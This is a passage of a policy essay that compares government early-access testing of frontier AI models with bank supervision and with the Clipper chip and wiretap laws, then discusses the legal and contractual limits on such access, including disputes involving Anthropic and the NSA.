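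Much bank supervision never reaches formal enforcement. When an examiner asks for a change, the bank usually makes it, partly because a poor confidential rating can hold up a merger. Some AI developers worry about similar informal pressure.

Placing examiners inside a company also doesn't guarantee that they will notice trouble. JPMorgan Chase had dozens of bank examiners on site in 2012, when its traders lost about $6 billion. A Senate investigation later found that the bank's regulator had missed warning signs.

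Banks also get protections such as deposit insurance and access to emergency loans in return for supervision, but a developer that lends the government a model gets nothing comparable. A bank examiner has no official use for the bank's money, whereas the NSA may well want to use the model it is testing.

### Wiretaps and encryption

Governments have also demanded access to encrypted communications for a limited purpose, usually to let police carry out court-approved searches. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt phone calls while two government agencies kept the keys. Companies did not have to use it, but the government hoped to make it standard by buying the devices itself and making them easier to export. Few customers wanted them. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access,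 and the plan soon failed. The government's purchasing power did not make the voluntary scheme compulsory, because buyers had alternatives.

A compulsory scheme with its own legal basis lasted longer, but it still expanded. In 1994 Congress required phone companies, but not internet services, to build their networks so that police could carry out lawful wiretaps. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission interpreted the law to cover broadband providers and many internet phone services, without a new statute. In 2024 hackers linked to China broke into several American phone companies and reportedly reached systems used for those police wiretaps.

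Early access to a model requires much less of a company than a wiretap law does. A wiretap law permanently changes a product for every customer, while a developer can lend testers one copy of a model without changing anyone else's. The testers also want to examine the model rather than read its users' messages.

However, a state would find it easier to extend its powers over AI than over encryption. Anyone can publish encryption software and run it on an ordinary computer, but Leicht and Belfield both point out that frontier AI needs hardware that a state can control. So the defeat of the Clipper chip offers little reassurance to developers of closed models, though it may offer some to people who publish weights.

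### Law, contracts and an untested refusal

In the United States, better wording in the June order could not by itself have fully separated early access from wider state powers in law. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export law, even though that law had no ready category for a model's weights. According to Harvard Law Review, a Biden-era rule was meant to create one, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Legal separation therefore requires limits on the older powers as well as on access.

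Contracts can help keep early access separate from wider state powers. In May, while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the government and the company were finalising a classified agreement to keep Anthropic's products available to the NSA. Officials said the agreement would bar use of the model on Americans' data and would not contain the "any lawful use" clause that had started the dispute. The White House wanted it to be a template for agreements with other companies. If the final text matched that description, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, accepted a limit on use very similar to one Anthropic had demanded in the dispute. But outsiders cannot read a classified contract, and normally only the two parties could enforce it.

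The government has its own reason to keep access and control separate. When Anthropic shut down its models to comply with the June export order, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One. The order was meant to protect national security, but it interrupted the agency's use of the model for that purpose.

No one will know whether the separation holds in practice until a developer refuses early access. Meta went without a testing agreement for a while in June and suffered no reported penalty, but it did not then have a model that worried officials as much as Mythos did. A better test would be whether a company with such a model could decline the 30 days of early access, release the model anyway and keep winning federal contracts. Congress could forbid agencies from penalizing bidders for refusing, but a company would still struggle to prove that an official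 had marked down its bid for that reason.
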